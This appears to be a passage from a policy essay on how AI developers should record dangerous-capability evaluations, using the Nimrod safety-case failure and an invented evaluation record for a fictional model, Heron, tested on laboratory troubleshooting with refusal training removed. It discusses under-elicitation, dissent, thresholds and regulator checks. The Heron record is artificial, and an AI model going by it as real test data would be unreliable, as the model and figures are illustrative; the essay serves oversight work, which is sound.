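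The author should also state whether the conclusion needs both claims or only one. The conclusion can survive a mistake in one claim if the other is enough, but the doubts add up when every claim must be true. Five independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true have only a 59% chance of all being true. McCaslin and colleagues praise safety cases for connecting evidence to conclusions, but consider them much more detailed than a model report needs to be.

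A detailed safety case can still miss a fatal hazard. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared the aircraft's safety case over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

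BAE Systems had left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", yet in 2004 it gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

BAE had used the format's label for unfinished work, so the format wasn't the problem. Anyone who counted the open hazards could have seen that the job wasn't done. A safety case for an AI model could go wrong in the same way if everyone involved already expects the release to go ahead.

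Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers and not just defend a conclusion. The Nimrod is a single example and doesn't show how often safety cases fail, but it suggests that unfinished items belong next to the conclusion, where readers will see them.

### One evaluation, recorded twice

Suppose a company tests an imaginary model called Heron on questions about failed laboratory experiments. It wants to know whether Heron could help a beginner who is trying to make something dangerous. A thin record might look like this:

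```yaml
model: Heron
test: laboratory troubleshooting
score: 0.53
result: pass
```

Here "pass" means that the score was below the company's threshold for concern. A fuller record of the same evaluation might look like this:

```yaml
claim: Heron is worse than a doctoral student at fixing failed experiments.
threat: A beginner working alone uses Heron to get past laboratory problems.
why_this_test: >
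  The biologists we consulted said beginners usually give up
  when an experiment fails and they can't tell why.
model: Heron, build of October 14, with refusal training removed
settings: saved automatically by the harness (linked log)
scoring: one point for naming the actual cause of the failure
result: 64 right out of 120 (53%), 95% interval 44% to 62%
not_tested:
  - 30 of the 150 planned questions, because the harness couldn't send photographs
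  - a person and Heron working together
elicitation: >
  Two people improved the prompts for three days.
  Scores after each day were 41%, 48% and 53%.
threshold: 60%, the average of 20 doctoral students; set on October 1
reasoning: >
  These questions are easier than real laboratory work, so a model
  that scores below the students is unlikely to replace an expert.
dissent: >
  One of the four evaluators would not support the claim,
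  because the score was still rising when time ran out.
decision: release without web search; retest by January 15
decided_by: R. Osei, head of safety
void_if:
  - the company retrains Heron or gives it web search
  - anyone reaches 60% with better prompts
```

An overseer could use the second record to answer several questions that the first leaves open:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What danger was the test about? | Help for a beginner working alone |
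| Did the model fail or refuse? | It failed, because the testers had removed its refusal training |
| Could its true success rate be above the threshold? | Yes, since the interval extends to 62% |
| Could the missing questions change the result? | Only if Heron got at least 26 of the 30 right |
| Had the testers reached the model's limit? | Probably not |
| Did the company choose the threshold after seeing the score? | No, if the date is right |
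| Did anyone disagree? | One of the four evaluators |
| Who made the decision? | R. Osei |
| When does the result stop applying? | After retraining, web search or a score of 60% |

The fuller record makes the pass look much weaker and helps the overseer decide what to ask for. The 30 missing questions are a minor worry, because Heron would need to get 87% of them right to reach 60% overall, and it got only 53% of the others right. The rising score is more serious. The second and third days of work added 12 points to the first day's 41%, and seven more would take Heron over the threshold. Another week of elicitation would therefore be more useful than fixing the harness so that it can send photographs.

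An overseer may also disagree with the reasoning. For example, beating a doctoral student might be the wrong standard if a beginner needs much less help than that. The fuller record includes the reasoning that the thin record leaves out, so two people can find where they disagree, as they can with SSVC's separate answers. A single confidence rating, like Gemara's optional one, could show that the evaluators had doubts but not that the doubts were about elicitation.

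Some of this information works well as data, because software can compare the interval with the threshold, count the untested questions, and alert the overseer when the company retrains the model. The explanations of why the test matters and why one evaluator dissented have to stay as prose, because the useful part is whatever the form's designer didn't expect. The result and the claim have separate fields, like observations and findings in OSCAL, so the overseer can reject the claim and still use the 53% result.

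### Objections to longer records

One objection is that longer forms produce more boilerplate. Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on how to evaluate AI, which is far too many to give each one its own field.

Specific questions help evaluators record their judgement. McCaslin and colleagues, for example, replaced vague prompts, such as how the developer built a test, with narrower ones, such as what experience the question-writers had. Designers can check a proposed field by asking whether an evaluator could copy the answer from another model's record without making it false. A field that accepts "We elicited the model thoroughly" fails this check, but one that requires figures such as "41%, 48% and 53%" passes.

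That is a reason to require a short list of fields that are hard to answer generically. Seven from the Heron record seem worth requiring: what the evaluators didn't test, how much elicitation they did, how uncertain the result is, what the threshold was and when they set it, who disagreed, who decided, and what would void the result. The harness can fill in the model version, temperature and length limit automatically.

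The dissent field is the most vulnerable, because "none" is always the easiest answer. Under STREAM, a developer that reports no disagreement has to explain how it would have handled one, but this invites a stock paragraph about the company's procedures. It might work better to have each evaluator privately estimate the chance that the model is over the threshold before any discussion. Estimates of 5%, 10%, 10% and 40% would reveal a disagreement without anyone having to formally object.

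Language models make the boilerplate problem worse. A company could ask one to write the reasoning, the limitations and even a believable dissent, all specific enough to the model under test to pass the copying check. Banning generated text probably wouldn't work, because overseers can't reliably detect it and an honest evaluator may reasonably use a language model to tidy a draft.

Overseers can instead check the prose against evidence that is harder to invent. The harness's logs should show runs on three different days with scores of 41%, 48% and 53%. For a random sample of records, the regulator could also interview the decision-maker and the evaluators separately. If R. Osei can't explain why the threshold was 60%, the reasoning field probably doesn't describe how the company made its decision. These interviews would take time, but there are only a few large developers.

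A detailed record could help an attacker. The prompts that raised Heron's score might raise it for someone else too, and the questions could contain dangerous information. Publishing the questions could also contaminate the test, and developers may want to keep their elicitation methods from competitors.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Heron's public record could contain everything shown above, while the questions, prompts and transcripts go into a restricted annex. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement about them. That party should describe what it checked. "We read all 120 answers and agreed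 with the scoring of 117" is much more useful than "we reviewed the annex".

Independent researchers can't examine what is in a restricted annex, and companies will be tempted to classify embarrassing details as dangerous. The public record should therefore list what the annex contains and give a reason for each omission, so that outsiders can at least question the choice.

Legal liability is the hardest objection to answer. If somebody later uses Heron to cause harm, a lawyer will quote the dissent field first. A company that expects this may discourage evaluators from writing down their doubts, or even discussing them. Putting the dissent in a restricted annex may not help, because a court can often order a company to hand over confidential documents.

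A mandatory field reduces the problem a little, since neither a company nor its competitors can avoid the risk by leaving the question out. A record can also protect a company by showing that it took an objection seriously and changed its plans. But lawmakers may have to offer more, such as limits on using an honestly recorded doubt as proof of negligence. The Princeton researchers point out that aviation has learned a great deal from anonymous reports to its safety reporting system. AI records could similarly leave out the dissenter's name but keep that of the decision-maker, who has to answer for the release.

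### Showing gaps or giving grades

Evaluation Cards signal missing information but have no pass mark, and Reuel and colleagues designed them to be useful even when partly completed. The cards include only items likely to appear in published material. Decisions about the process, such as commitments made before a test or changes made during it, go into separate linked records. These choices make the cards easy to adopt, but much of the Heron record would be outside the card, if it existed at all.

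McCaslin and colleagues grade reports by giving each STREAM criterion one point, half a point or none. They consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any criterion. Grades appeal to overseers because they give companies a reason to supply missing information. The State Department's experience with iPost suggests that people will work to improve a grade.

Adding up the points would be a mistake, however. A report that met 22 of 23 criteria but left out elicitation would score 96%. One that described elicitation well but missed five minor details would score 78%, even though an overseer would probably learn more from it. A high score is also easy to misread, because STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, and a bad test can earn full marks if it is reported well. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe,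 but a company with full marks would have an incentive to advertise them. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting formats could encourage gaming.

A regulator could avoid most of these problems by strictly checking that the answers are there and leaving human readers to judge their quality. It would return any filing that left one of the seven mandatory fields blank, accept "we didn't test this" as an answer, and show other omissions without grading them. The Heron record would meet that standard despite its narrow pass and unresolved disagreement. Someone at the regulator would still have to read it and decide whether to ask for another week of testing.
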